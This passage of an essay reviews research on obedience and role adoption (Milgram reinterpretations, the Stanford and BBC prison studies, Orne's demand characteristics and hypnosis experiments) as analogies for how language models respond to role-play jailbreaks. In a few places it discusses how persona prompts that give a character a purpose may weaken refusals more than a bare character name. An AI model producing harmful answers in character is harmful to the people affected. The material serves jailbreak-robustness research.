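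The second prod worked best throughout, and Haslam and colleagues credit its appeal to science. But in their ratings of the four prods, the share of raters who saw an appeal to science was perfectly correlated with the share who saw a justification, so the volunteers may have responded to hearing any reason at all. The order to continue was also odd, because the statement that people had no choice appeared directly above a button for stopping. No experimenter was watching and no victim protested. The conclusion that "people do not naturally obey orders" is far too strong for an experiment of this kind.

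Gibson argues that the failure of orders does not show that participants weren't obeying. He describes one man in the version where the participant had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. When the learner refused to touch the plate any more, the experimenter asked the man to push the hand down, and the man only asked whether he should repeat the question. At 450 volts he asked whether to start again from the beginning of the list. He never resisted, and the experimenter never had to go beyond polite instructions.

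Gibson argues that people can obey without being given a direct order. The laboratory, the university and the experimenter's evident control of the session already made it clear what participants were supposed to do, and the prods were a last resort when this had not worked. On this view, the failure of the fourth prod is weak evidence about the strength of authority, because the experimenter used it only on people over whom his authority was already failing. Gibson seems right about the prod, but so broad a definition of obedience can include nearly anyone who carries on under an authority, even someone who does so simply because they find the research valuable.

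Künstler proposes more specifically that participants had agreed in advance to rules under which each wrong answer called for a stronger shock, so the learner's mistakes obliged them to continue without any further order. On this account, the experimenter had power because he could release them from the commitment, and each prod amounted to a refusal to do so.

### Engaged followership and what participants said

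According to the engaged followership account, obedience depends on whether the participant identifies more with the experimenter, as a representative of science, or with the learner, as a representative of ordinary people. Anything that strengthens identification with the experimenter should raise obedience, and anything that strengthens identification with the learner should lower it.

The main evidence is a 2012 rating study, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*. Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith asked 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year students who had not yet studied Milgram to rate how much each version of Milgram's experiment encouraged participants to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Haslam and colleagues call the ratings an extremely good predictor of how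 many participants in each version went to 450 volts.

This passes a kind of moderator test, since one idea accounts for the direction of many of Milgram's effects. But the raters judged descriptions of the versions of the experiment, and nobody measured whether Milgram's participants identified with anyone. A rater who reads that the learner sat in the same room may well say that this encourages identification with him. Participants in that version may have stopped because they identified with the learner, or because it is harder to hurt someone you can see.

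The online experiment did measure identification, with awkward results. Participants identified with the goals of the research (an average of 4.96 on a 7-point scale) and with psychological science (5.41), but not much with the researchers themselves (3.02). Haslam and colleagues reply that their theory concerns identification with the experimenter as a representative of science, not as an individual. This distinction is fair. A more serious problem for the theory is that none of these scores differed reliably between the four prods. If the second prod kept people going by strengthening their identification with science, those who read it should have identified with science more. But only 68 people answered all the questions, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

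The interviews are even less favourable. Jarrett reports that fewer than 25% of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, even though Hollander and Turowetz counted such mentions as broadly as they could. Only 6 of all 91 interviewees used the word "science" or "scientific". Just under 60% of the obedient participants said they had been following instructions, which fits Milgram's theory better. About 10% said they had taken the money and were keeping their side of the bargain.

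Supporters of engaged followership had relied on different statements, which came from a survey Milgram sent participants in the weeks and months after their sessions. Many replied that they were glad to have taken part in important research, but by then they had learned the real purpose of the experiment. Someone who has found out that he obeyed orders to shock a stranger for nothing may be eager to believe that it was for a good cause, so these replies are poor evidence of what participants thought during the experiment.

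The interviews have their own problems. The interviewer had just played the experimenter, so a participant who told him "I was following instructions" was also blaming him. Gibson argues persuasively that obedient participants were explaining themselves to someone, and that Hollander and Turowetz should not have read their explanations as reports of earlier thoughts. People can also act out of an allegiance they never put into words, so participants' rare use of the word "science" does not rule out allegiance to science as a motive.

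Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, went further and claimed that the interviews confirmed their own theory of followership. The claim has some merit, because a participant who assumes the experimenter would never let anyone come to harm has in a sense taken his side. But if trust, following instructions and enthusiasm for science all count as followership, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

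Hollander and Turowetz prefer an explanation with several processes. In an article for Hachette Learning, they suggest that many participants were confused because one man told them to go on while another demanded that they stop, and that they coped by treating the situation as normal and acting as if the learner was not "really" being harmed. This is close to disbelief, but in their account the doubt was a way of getting through the session and need not have come before it.

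### The rules that obedient participants broke

All of these accounts assume that the participants who went to the end were carrying out the memory test. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked this in 2026, using 136 complete recordings from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one. Petrova (2026) describes their method in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*. For every shock, the participant was supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a participant left out a step or performed it in a way that defeated its purpose.

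Participants had ample opportunity to learn this routine. Robbins notes that they practised it on ten word pairs while the experimenter corrected their mistakes. The experimenter also told them that following the procedure exactly was very important, and printed instructions lay on the desk throughout.

Every obedient participant broke at least one rule of the procedure, although they always pressed the switch. On average, they broke a rule in 48.4% of their shock sequences. Participants who eventually refused broke a rule in an average of 30.6% of the sequences they completed before refusing, and seven of them broke none. Violations were rare at the start, rose steeply as the learner's protests grew, and stayed frequent after he fell silent.

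Part of the gap between 48.4% and 30.6% may be due to timing. People who refused left before the end, so the quiet early stage, when everyone made few violations, took up more of their sessions. It is fairer to compare what the two groups did while the learner was protesting. Obedient participants read the next question over his protests in 28.7% of those sequences, and disobedient participants did so in 9.4%. According to Robbins, the obedient group did this more often at every point where the learner protested, so the difference can't be due only to their hearing more of the later, louder protests.

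Reading questions aloud while the learner was protesting also mattered more than forgetting to announce a voltage. A learner who is shouting cannot hear the question and will presumably get it wrong, which brings the next shock. A participant who wanted the memory test to succeed, or who wanted to spare the learner, would have waited for the shouting to stop.

Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the experiment had lost its scientific purpose and, with it, the justification for the shocks. The experimenter rarely objected when a step was skipped, and they suggest that his silence worked as a form of coercive control. This term comes from research on domestic violence and describes domination that needs no explicit threats. It can operate through isolation, close regulation of small actions and the gradual acceptance of worsening conditions. The participant still had to give the shocks even though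 the stated rules no longer applied, and Kaposi and Sumeghy think this compromised the participant's freedom to choose.

Gibson's transcript contains an exchange that fits this reading. When the man in the hand-holding version failed to produce an audible shock at 450 volts, the experimenter quickly told him to make sure he heard the buzz and to give the punishment again. Kaposi had argued in an earlier article, *‘Please continue’*, that the pressure worked because participants did not recognise it as pressure, and that they inevitably quit once the experimenter seemed rude. "Inevitably" seems too strong, given the man who was told he had no choice and still went to 450 volts.

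The recordings cannot show why participants broke the rules. Petrova reports that Kaposi and Sumeghy don't rule out anxiety, stress, forgetfulness or deliberate coping. Participants may also have thought the screams were acted and seen no reason to wait for them to end, or they may have wanted to get an unbearable session over with. The experimenter may have stayed silent simply because Milgram had scripted replies for participants who balked at giving shocks but none for those who forgot to announce a voltage. His silence could still have affected participants in the way Kaposi and Sumeghy describe. Testing this would require comparing sessions in which the experimenter corrects every lapse with sessions in which he says nothing.

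The finding weakens some of the alternatives. On Künstler's account, participants were applying rules they had accepted, yet the ones who went furthest broke the most rules and reliably kept only the one about pressing the switch. The finding is also hard to reconcile with engaged followership, because people who cared about a study of memory would not be expected to make the test impossible. Supporters of that explanation can answer that a person may believe in a project and still carry it out badly under stress.

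### Four accounts of what the participant complied with

| Explanation | What the participant was complying with | Evidence in its favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | The experimenter's will, with responsibility handed over to him | Just under 60% of obedient interviewees said they had followed instructions | The clearest order worked worst, and participants ignored many instructions |
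| Engaged followership | The goal of the research, which they thought worthwhile | Ratings of identification predict obedience across versions | Few interviewees mentioned the value of the research |
| Disbelief | The routine of a study they thought harmless | Full believers gave lower average shocks in 18 of 23 versions | It does not explain the distress or the effect of the experimenter's absence |
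| Coercive control | An unspoken demand to keep giving shocks after the other rules had lapsed | Participants skipped every kind of step except the shock | Nobody has varied the experimenter's silence |

More than one of these explanations may be true, even of the same person. A man could begin out of respect for science, start to doubt the danger when the learner screamed, and then keep pressing switches because nobody had told him he could stop.

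The accounts disagree about what would have made him stop sooner. If he was in the agentic state, telling him that he alone was responsible should have helped. If he was an engaged follower, he should have stopped on learning that the research was worthless. If he doubted that the learner was in danger, proof of the danger should have stopped him. If he was under coercive control, the experimenter would have had to halt the session when the procedure broke down. Researchers can make each of these changes separately in a prompt to a language model, which is a more precise test than asking whether the model "obeys".

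## The Stanford prison study and other tests of role adoption

An experimenter told Milgram's participants to continue, but a role-play jailbreak often contains no such order. The closest human parallel to such a prompt is the Stanford prison study of 1971, which Zimbardo ran with graduate students Craig Haney and Curtis Banks.

### Six days in a basement

Seventy-five men answered a newspaper advertisement offering $15 a day to take part in a psychological study of "prison life". For *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, Haney, Banks and Zimbardo chose the 24 who seemed most stable, most mature and least involved in antisocial behaviour, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. One man withdrew and two reserves stayed at home, which left 11 guards and 10 prisoners.

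The guards attended a meeting the day before the prisoners arrived. The researchers told them to keep enough order for the prison to function and forbade physical violence. Otherwise, according to Haney and colleagues, the guards received only minimal guidelines, so that their behaviour would show their own reactions to the situation. They wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, carried batons, and worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three. Police officers arrested the prisoners at home. The prisoners then lived in the cells day and night, wearing numbered smocks and a chain around one ankle.

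Roll calls took ten minutes on the first day, but some later lasted several hours. The guards began to treat sleeping, eating and going to the toilet as privileges that prisoners had to earn. Five prisoners left early, four of them after crying, rage and acute anxiety. Zimbardo stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks.

The researchers judged that at least a third of the guards became far more aggressive and dehumanising than anyone would expect in a simulation. Others were tough but fair, and a few were passive. A third of the 11 guards is about four men. If each guard had acted independently, four out of 11 would be compatible with a true share of about 11% to 69%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the most hostile guard on each shift took the lead and others copied him.

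Haney and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the guards' later aggression came "simply as a 'natural' consequence of being in the uniform of a 'guard'" and using the power that went with it. They also thought they had gone further than Milgram, because their guards had no dominant authority figure over them. By 2007, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, Zimbardo was using the study to explain corporate fraud, military torture and genocide.

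Random assignment supports part of this conclusion. The guards and prisoners scored alike on personality tests beforehand, so the difference in their behaviour must have come mostly from their positions. But a guard's position included a briefing, a baton, control over other people's food and sleep, and two colleagues to impress. Zimbardo, who acted as prison superintendent, also let the harassment go on. The study had no comparison group of guards who were given the role without the briefing, so it cannot show that the role alone was enough to cause the behaviour.

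### What the researchers told the guards

In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Thibault Le Texier (2019) concluded from the study's archives and interviews with 15 participants that the guards had received precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners. In a recording of the briefing, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear and a sense that the prisoners' lives were under the guards' total control. He added, "We're going to take away their individuality in various ways."

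Le Texier also found that nobody had told the guards they were subjects of the experiment. This agrees with the 1973 report, in which Haney and colleagues wrote that the guards generally believed the study was about the prisoners. Someone who thinks he is helping run an experiment has a reason to create the conditions the experimenters want, regardless of how he thinks guards behave. In 1975 Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi used a questionnaire to test whether outsiders could guess those conditions.

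Le Texier also traced some of the prison's rules to a mock prison that students in one of Zimbardo's classes had run three months earlier. One of those students, David Jaffe, became the "warden" at Stanford. Haney and colleagues credited the rules to the guards and the warden, and mentioned Jaffe's earlier work only in a footnote thanking him for having "pre-tested some of the variables". Readers of their report could therefore easily mistake routines the staff had brought with them for ones that grew out of the guards' roles.

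The most telling evidence concerns a guard who would not join in. On the first day he walked away during a roll call, and Jaffe took him aside. *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Zimbardo, 2018) quotes the recording, in which Jaffe told him that "every guard is going to be what we call a 'tough guard'" and that the experiment depended largely on how the guards behaved. Jaffe had to ask because the uniform, the baton and the title had not made this guard tough.

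The psychologists Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Jay Van Bavel see the conversation as an example of "identity leadership", which means getting people to act by persuading them that they belong to a group and that the action serves its cause. In *Rethinking the nature of cruelty* (2019), they argue that the experimenters directly encouraged the guards to act tough by presenting toughness as a way to serve prison reform, which the study was supposed to help by exposing what prisons do to people. Haslam and Reicher's theory of engaged followership, which they apply to Milgram's participants, describes the same process from the followers' side. *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, the three psychologists' popular account in Scientific American, states flatly that merely assigning people to be guards did not lead them naturally to cruelty. The recordings show that the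 staff tried to lead the guards. They are weaker evidence that this leadership caused the cruelty, because the study had no comparison group of guards who were not led this way.

Critics also point to the harshest guard, Dave Eshelman, whom the prisoners nicknamed "John Wayne". He later said he had been playing a part modelled on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*. His account weakens the idea that the uniform transformed him, but deliberately playing a guard is still role adoption. Most of the guards told the researchers that they had been "just playing the role", and none of them doubted that the prisoners' distress was real. The prisoners suffered whether or not the guards were acting, and a harmful answer from a model is just as harmful when the model gives it in character.

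### Zimbardo's defence

Zimbardo replies that Jaffe's request was mild compared with the pressure real wardens put on their staff, and that nobody told the guards to be brutal. The timing also seems to support him, since no guard behaved in a dominant way during the first two shifts, despite the briefing and Jaffe's request. That changed on the second day, when the prisoners rebelled and the guards put the rebellion down. One guard then declared the prisoners dangerous, and several guards became much tougher. On this account, the conflict between the two groups mattered more than anything the staff had said.

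The guards also went well beyond firmness. On the fifth night, Eshelman and the two other guards on his shift forced the prisoners into a sexually humiliating game and laughed at them for about ten minutes. The known instructions did not include this. The briefing gave the guards a goal and permission to pursue it, but they chose many of the methods themselves. A theory of leadership does not explain those choices much better than a theory of roles does.

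The 1973 report contains the strongest evidence against the idea that guards were only trying to please the researchers. According to the report, harassment was often worse on the way to the toilet, where no equipment could record it. One guard kept a prisoner in solitary confinement longer than the guards' own rules allowed and tried to hide this from the researchers, whom he thought too soft. This evidence is thin, however, because it consists of a few incidents and the claim about toilet trips relies on what people said after the study.

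The recordings cannot settle the question, because the researchers tended to film the most dramatic events. To show that harassment increased, they compared two of the first roll calls with two of the last. Impersonal forms of address, such as a prisoner's number, rose from none to 5.4 per unit of time. With only four roll calls compared, even this rise was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

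Zimbardo's argument from the differences between guards is weaker. He says that some men remained "good guards" throughout, so the instructions cannot have dictated how guards behaved, and that the cruel ones "chose to act on their own initiative". But the good guards had the same role as the cruel ones, so by the same reasoning the role did not determine behaviour either. It is also hard to reconcile guards being cruel on their own initiative with the original claim that cruelty was the natural consequence of wearing the uniform. In 2018 Zimbardo described the study as a cautionary tale about what might happen to people who underestimate social roles and outside pressure. That claim is more defensible, and few of his critics would reject it.

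He also concedes that the study had no independent observer, which he calls its major flaw. He had become absorbed in his duties as superintendent and stopped noticing the prisoners' suffering. He ended the study only after a visitor, the psychologist Christina Maslach, persuaded him to.

Some of the evidence about the prisoners is equally hard to interpret. Douglas Korpi, the first to leave, once called the experience the most upsetting of his life, but later said he had faked his breakdown. At a mock parole hearing, three of five prisoners offered to give up all their pay in exchange for release, yet went quietly back to their cells when told to wait for a decision. Haney and colleagues took this as proof of how real the prison had become, since men willing to give up their pay had no reason to stay. Reicher and Haslam offer a simpler explanation, which is that Zimbardo had led the prisoners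 to believe they could not leave.

Zimbardo and Haney answered Le Texier and the leadership account together in *American Psychologist* in 2020, again arguing that dehumanising environments strongly influence behaviour. Le Texier replied in *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020), but the journal's editors rejected it because they thought it added little and disliked its tone.

### Who volunteers for a prison study

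Random assignment makes guards and prisoners similar to each other, but it does not make either group typical of the public. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of the Stanford advertisement in campus newspapers. One invited students to "a psychological study of prison life" and the other to "a psychological study." Those who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, social dominance and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and lower on empathy and altruism.

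If the same was true in 1971, the study may have given power to men who were unusually willing to abuse it. This could explain why the guards became so cruel, but not why they behaved differently from the prisoners. The Stanford test results count against a large effect of this kind, because both groups' average scores for empathy and trust in others were near the middle of the normal range for men. But the researchers did not report scores for narcissism or social dominance. Carnahan and McFarland never made anyone a guard, so they could not show that such volunteers behave worse in the role.

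### The BBC prison study

In December 2001 Reicher and Haslam ran a mock prison in a film studio near London, and the BBC filmed it for television. In *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006), they say they wanted to find out when people accept an unequal position assigned to them and when they resist it, not to repeat the Stanford study exactly.

| | Stanford, 1971 | BBC, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
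| Participants | 11 guards and 10 prisoners, all college students | 5 guards and 10 prisoners (9 at the start), of varied age and class |
| Advice to guards | Create boredom, some fear and a sense of powerlessness | Keep the prison running smoothly, with no advice on how |
| Researchers' part | Superintendent and warden | Outside the hierarchy, with planned interventions |
| Changing groups | Not possible | One promotion to guard on Day 3, then no more |
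| Expected audience | The researchers | National television |
| Outcome | Guards in control when the study stopped on Day 6 | Prisoners ended the guards' rule on Day 6 |

The BBC guards had keys, a punishment cell, better food and the power to put prisoners on bread and water, but they hardly used any of it. Several feared becoming or looking authoritarian, and at the first meal they tried to give the prisoners their leftovers. They could not agree on discipline. Once the promotion had closed the only way for an individual to stop being a prisoner, the prisoners united against the guards. On Day 4 a prisoner threw his lunch to the ground and demanded better food, and one guard eventually ended the confrontation by agreeing to another prisoner's request for a cigarette. Two days later the prisoners broke out of a cell and occupied the guards' quarters.

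Most of the men then tried to live as a commune of equals, but it was in trouble by its second morning. Four of them planned a new and harsher prison with themselves as guards, and the study ended because its ethical rules did not allow the force they would have needed. Three of the four had been prisoners and one had been a guard, so the men most eager for a guard's power at the end were mostly men the researchers had not assigned to that role.

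Reicher and Haslam had predicted that the guards would embrace their high-status position from the start, so they had not designed the study to produce this result. They formed their explanation, that the guards never came to see themselves as a group, only after seeing what happened. The explanation also relies heavily on observation. The guards' sense of belonging to their group declined in the daily questionnaires, but with only five guards the decline was not statistically significant.

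Zimbardo rejected the BBC prison study from the beginning. He called it "scientifically irresponsible" and "made for TV", according to Times Higher Education's *The changing of the guard*, and disputed its scientific legitimacy in *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006). He objected that the participants knew their families and colleagues would see them on television, and that the researchers kept interrupting with announcements, tests and the contest for promotion. He argued that if the study showed the power of any situation, it was that of appearing on reality television.

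Reicher and Haslam answer that nobody could fake their behaviour for nearly nine days, and that constant cameras cannot explain why the prisoners became rebellious only after the promotion. They accept that the prospect of a television audience made some guards reluctant, which limits what the study can show about guards whom nobody is watching. The reluctance still counts against the original Stanford claim, because cruelty that disappears when a guard thinks about his reputation at home is not an automatic result of the role. In 2018 Zimbardo, Haney, Haslam and Reicher signed a joint statement, published in The Psychologist, calling both studies valid.

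### Robes, nurses' uniforms and lab coats

A mock prison changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of a uniform. In 1979 Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing tested costumes more directly by letting 60 women raise or lower the electric shocks that a stranger would supposedly receive. Some wore robes resembling those of the Ku Klux Klan, and the others wore nurses' uniforms. The experimenter explained the resemblance as a sewing accident and said that a hospital had lent the nurses' uniforms. On average, the women in robes raised the shocks and the women in nurses' uniforms lowered them.

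Johnson and Downing also made some of the women in each costume anonymous. The Stanford researchers had designed their uniforms to make people feel anonymous, and Zimbardo's earlier work had linked anonymity to a loss of restraint. In Johnson and Downing's experiment, what the costume stood for affected the women's behavior more than anonymity did. Anonymity made the women dressed as nurses significantly kinder but did not make the women in robes significantly harsher.

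The experiment is the best evidence that a role can influence behaviour without orders or a briefing, but it has two weaknesses. The experimenter's remarks drew attention to what the costumes resembled, so some women may have guessed what the study was about. And without a group in ordinary clothes, it is hard to say how much each costume contributed to the difference.

Later research on clothing has had mixed results. In 2012 Hajo Adam and Adam Galinsky introduced the term "enclothed cognition" for the idea that clothes affect the wearer's thinking through what they symbolise. People wearing a white lab coat made fewer errors on an attention test than people in their own clothes. In a second experiment, people paid closer attention when the researchers called the coat a doctor's than when they called it a painter's.

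Devin Burns and colleagues repeated the first experiment in a preregistered 2019 study and found no benefit from the coat. In 2023 Adam, Galinsky and Blaine Horton pooled the published studies and concluded that the early findings looked unreliable but the more recent ones held up better. Adam and Galinsky had proposed the idea themselves, so independent replications would be more convincing. Even a reliable effect on attention would be weak evidence that a uniform makes people willing to hurt someone.

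### The same title with different training

In 1979 Syd Lovibond and colleagues at the University of New South Wales ran several mock prisons in which the guards had the same title but worked under different regimes, a comparison the Stanford study lacked. One regime followed the practice of medium-security Australian prisons. In another, the guards learned to respect prisoners as individuals and involve them in decisions, and both groups were far less aggressive.

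Zimbardo cites this experiment as support because it traced hostility to the prison regime rather than to the personalities of guards or inmates. Reicher and Haslam cite it against him because it shows how much the guards' instructions matter. Both are right, because the situation changed how people behaved, and what changed in the situation was the guards' understanding of their job.

The BBC guards knew what the prison expected of them but did not want to do it. Their behaviour, and that of the Stanford guard who needed coaching, suggests that a role changes behaviour most when people know what it is for and accept it, and that a title alone has much less effect. This is an inference, because no experiment described here gave people only a title, and Johnson and Downing's costumes show that a familiar role can have some influence without any explanation. If models respond to roles as people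 do, a persona prompt that only names a character should weaken refusals less than one that also gives the character a purpose that the harmful answer would serve.

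## How participants act on what an experiment seems to want

The Stanford guards thought they were helping to run an experiment, and some may have been trying to do what the researchers seemed to want. Nine years earlier, the psychiatrist Martin Orne had argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) that nearly every volunteer does something similar. He objected to psychologists' habit of treating participants as passive objects that react to whatever the experimenter does. In his view, participants know they are in an experiment, wonder what it is for, and act partly on what they conclude.

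### Pointless sums and the good subject

To test whether hypnosis gives one person unusual control over another, Orne needed a task that people would refuse or soon abandon when awake. In a pilot study, each participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and instructions to add every adjacent pair, which came to 224 additions a sheet. The experimenter took away the participant's watch and said he would return eventually. Participants were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

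Orne then made the work obviously pointless. After each sheet, the participant took a card from a pile, and the instruction on every card was to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and begin the next one. People still carried on for several hours with little sign of annoyance. When the researchers asked them about the task, participants described a purpose they had found for it, such as a test of endurance.

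In an even simpler demonstration, Orne's team asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups. The usual response was "Why?" Similar people who had been invited to take part in a brief experiment usually asked "Where?" when given the same instruction.

Orne admits that this work was highly informal, with three or four people in each pilot group, so it can't show how common such compliance is. It does suggest that agreeing to be in an experiment changes which requests a person will accept as reasonable. Some of the willingness of Milgram's participants may have come from that agreement rather than from anything the experimenter said after the shocks began.

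Orne argued that participants want to be a "good subject", someone whose behaviour helps the study succeed. They often ask at the end whether they have ruined the experiment. To help, they try to work out what the researcher hopes to find from cues in campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change. Orne called these cues demand characteristics and thought that people respond to them largely without realising it. In one of his hypnosis studies, the effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

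The good subject resembles the engaged follower in the later theory about Milgram, since Orne also thought participants cooperated because they identified with the goals of science. But an engaged follower gives shocks because he thinks the research is worth the learner's pain, while a good subject gives them because he thinks the researcher needs that result.

Other psychologists doubted that participants are so helpful. In 1965 Milton Rosenberg proposed that they mostly worry about how a psychologist will judge them, which he called evaluation apprehension. An apprehensive participant tries to look normal, capable and decent, whatever the hypothesis is. Contrary participants do the opposite of what the researcher seems to want. Orne suspected that some of them do so in an effort to be honest. He thought cues probably work best when they convey the purpose of the study without being obvious,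 and that a student who sees exactly what the researcher expects may overcorrect.

These motives can lead to opposite behaviour in the same experiment. If one of Milgram's participants guessed that the study was about blind obedience, they would have had to go on to 450 volts to be a good subject but stop to look decent. Calling a result "just demand characteristics" therefore explains very little unless one also says what participants guessed and why they acted on it.

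### Separating the cues from the treatment

Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they guessed about the study, but neither side has much reason to be frank. A participant who admits that he saw through the study may spoil his own contribution, and the researcher would lose the data. Orne calls this a "pact of ignorance". He recommends starting with an open question about the study's purpose and refusing to accept "I don't know".

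Even a frank answer may be a guess the participant made from watching his own behaviour. To avoid this problem, researchers can describe the whole procedure to people who never go through it, show them the equipment, and ask what the study is about and how they would act. If their predictions match what real participants did, the cues may have been enough to produce the result.

Researchers can also keep the treatment constant and change only the cues. Orne and Karl Scheibe did this with sensory deprivation, the practice of cutting off sights and sounds, which seemed to disturb people's thinking. Their participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they experienced little deprivation. One group had signed an alarming release form and had a red panic button. The researchers told the other group, of ten people, that they were only controls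 and gave them no button. The group with the button showed more of the expected disturbance on 13 of 14 measures. Six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% threshold, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce.

Orne's best-known method is the simulating control, a participant whom the researchers ask to pretend. In a hypnosis study it works like this:

1. One experimenter screens volunteers and selects some who respond strongly to hypnosis and some who do not respond at all.
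2. He asks the unresponsive ones to act as if they were hypnotised and try to fool a second experimenter, an experienced hypnotist. He does not tell them what the study will involve.
3. The hypnotist tests everyone without knowing who is pretending, so he gives both groups the same instructions and the same unintended hints.
4. The researchers compare what the two groups did.

If participants pretending to be hypnotised behave like the hypnotised participants, the behaviour is not evidence that hypnosis has a special power, because people could work out from the situation what to do. The hypnotised participants may still have acted that way for a different reason.

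### Snakes and acid

Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, applied this method to the claim that hypnosis can make people do dangerous or antisocial things. Two researchers had drawn that conclusion from studies in 1939 and 1952, in which hypnotised people reached for a dangerous snake and threw acid at a research assistant. In the 1939 study, 41 of 42 people who were awake would not even go near the snake.

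Orne and Evans repeated the 1952 procedure at the University of Sydney. The hypnotist told each participant to pick up a venomous red-bellied black snake, take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with bare fingers, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible sheet of glass protected the participant from the snake. The coin was really in acid, but the hypnotist washed the participant's hand straight afterwards. He secretly replaced the acid with a harmless coloured liquid before asking the participant to throw it.

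| Group (six people each) | What the experimenter's manner conveyed | What they attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | He expected them to comply | Five attempted everything; one became upset at a harmless lizard and went no further |
| Pretending to be hypnotised | He expected them to comply | All six attempted everything |
| Awake, in the role of ordinary controls | He expected them to comply | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake |
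| Awake, treated as in the 1939 study | He expected them to refuse | Three reached for the snake; one attempted the acid tasks |

The pretenders complied at least as readily as the hypnotised participants, and some threw the container along with the liquid. This rules out the inference that the earlier researchers had drawn from seeing hypnotised participants do things that waking participants refused to do. Those researchers had pressed only the hypnotised participants to comply. Orne and Evans stress that their result leaves open whether hypnosis could ever make someone do harm. Testing that would require an act that participants believed was truly dangerous, and Orne and Evans doubted that an experiment could provide one.

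The waking groups matter more for the comparison with Milgram. Five of six people attempted the acid tasks when the experimenter took their compliance for granted, compared with one of six when his manner suggested that they would refuse. With groups this small, the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.08 on a two-sided exact test), and the experimenter also pressed the first group harder. Orne and Evans tried the tasks on university colleagues who were not formally participants, and all of them refused, even for the task with the coin.

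In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone who had complied said they had felt quite safe because they assumed that responsible scientists had taken precautions. Some guessed that someone had milked the snake of its venom, and others that the assistant would duck. One thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. They were right that nobody would be seriously hurt, so their compliance shows trust in the experimenters more clearly than a willingness to do harm.

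### Was Milgram's experimenter a sign of danger or of safety?

Orne and Holland (1968) argued in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions* that Milgram's participants had reasoned in much the same way. The experimenter sat calmly taking notes while a man screamed. Milgram treated this calm as the demand of a legitimate authority, but a participant could just as well have taken it as a sign that nobody was being hurt. Orne and Holland compared the shocks to a magician's guillotine. An audience member will release the blade over another volunteer's neck, perhaps with a nervous laugh, because he knows the magician would not allow a beheading.

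Participants had other reasons to be suspicious. The experimenter could easily have read out the words and pressed the switches himself, so a thoughtful participant might have wondered why the study needed a "teacher". Shocks marked as dangerous also seemed hard to justify for a modest study of memory.

Orne and Holland use the argument to explain why obedience fell as the learner came closer. Good acting at close range is more convincing than thumps on a wall, so more participants would have believed the pain was real. The same reasoning might explain why obedience also fell when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, which is otherwise hard to attribute to disbelief. An experimenter who has left the room may not know how badly the learner is doing, so his calm is less reassuring. When two experimenters disagreed, the one who called for a halt would also have suggested that something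 was wrong.

The idea that participants obeyed because they doubted the danger fits many results and deserves to be taken seriously. But it is hard to disprove, because nearly anything that lowers obedience can also be described as making the danger more believable. To test it, a researcher would have to measure belief in each version of the experiment before participants learned the truth, and Milgram's questionnaires came too late for that.

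Holland tried to test it in his doctoral research in 1967. He restaged the experiment and questioned participants carefully afterwards, and three-quarters said they had not really believed the deception. In pilot sessions, participants were so sure that the silent learner had escaped or been released that Holland had to add moans. He also ran two groups with good reason to be suspicious. A colleague warned one group that something would be "fishy" and asked them to behave like ordinary participants. The colleague told the other group that the real shocks were only a tenth of the marked strength, or about 45 volts at most. Neither group's obedience differed significantly from that of the ordinary participants. All three groups showed signs of severe anxiety, and an experimenter who didn't know who was in which group could not tell them apart.

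These results show that someone who knows about the deception can behave just like someone who doesn't, but they don't show that Milgram's own participants knew. Some of Holland's participants may have heard of Milgram's experiment, which had been in print for four years by then. Perry and colleagues also later found that participants who fully believed the deception tended to stop sooner, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that belief made no difference to how far people went.

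In a 1972 reply, Milgram pointed out that about four in five of his participants had said they fully or probably believed the shocks were real, and he ridiculed the idea that people had sweated, trembled and stuttered to please him. He also denied that the relationship between experimenter and participant is unique, since people meet legitimate authority in many other places.

Participants' distress doesn't prove that they believed the shocks were real. People's hearts beat faster in the virtual-reality version too, even though they knew the learner was computer-generated. Distress doesn't prove that participants were acting either, although Orne and Holland say that much of it was deliberate in Holland's study. Milgram's last point, about Hofling's nurses, is stronger because they were at work and didn't know they were in an experiment, yet nearly all of them set out to give the overdose.

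Orne and Holland's most confident argument concerns the learner's heart trouble. They say that no experimenter would calmly order shocks for a man who had complained of chest pain and then fallen silent, so participants who kept obeying must not have believed the scene. But this assumes that people who did believe it would have stopped, which is what Milgram was trying to find out.

### Guessing the purpose of the prison study

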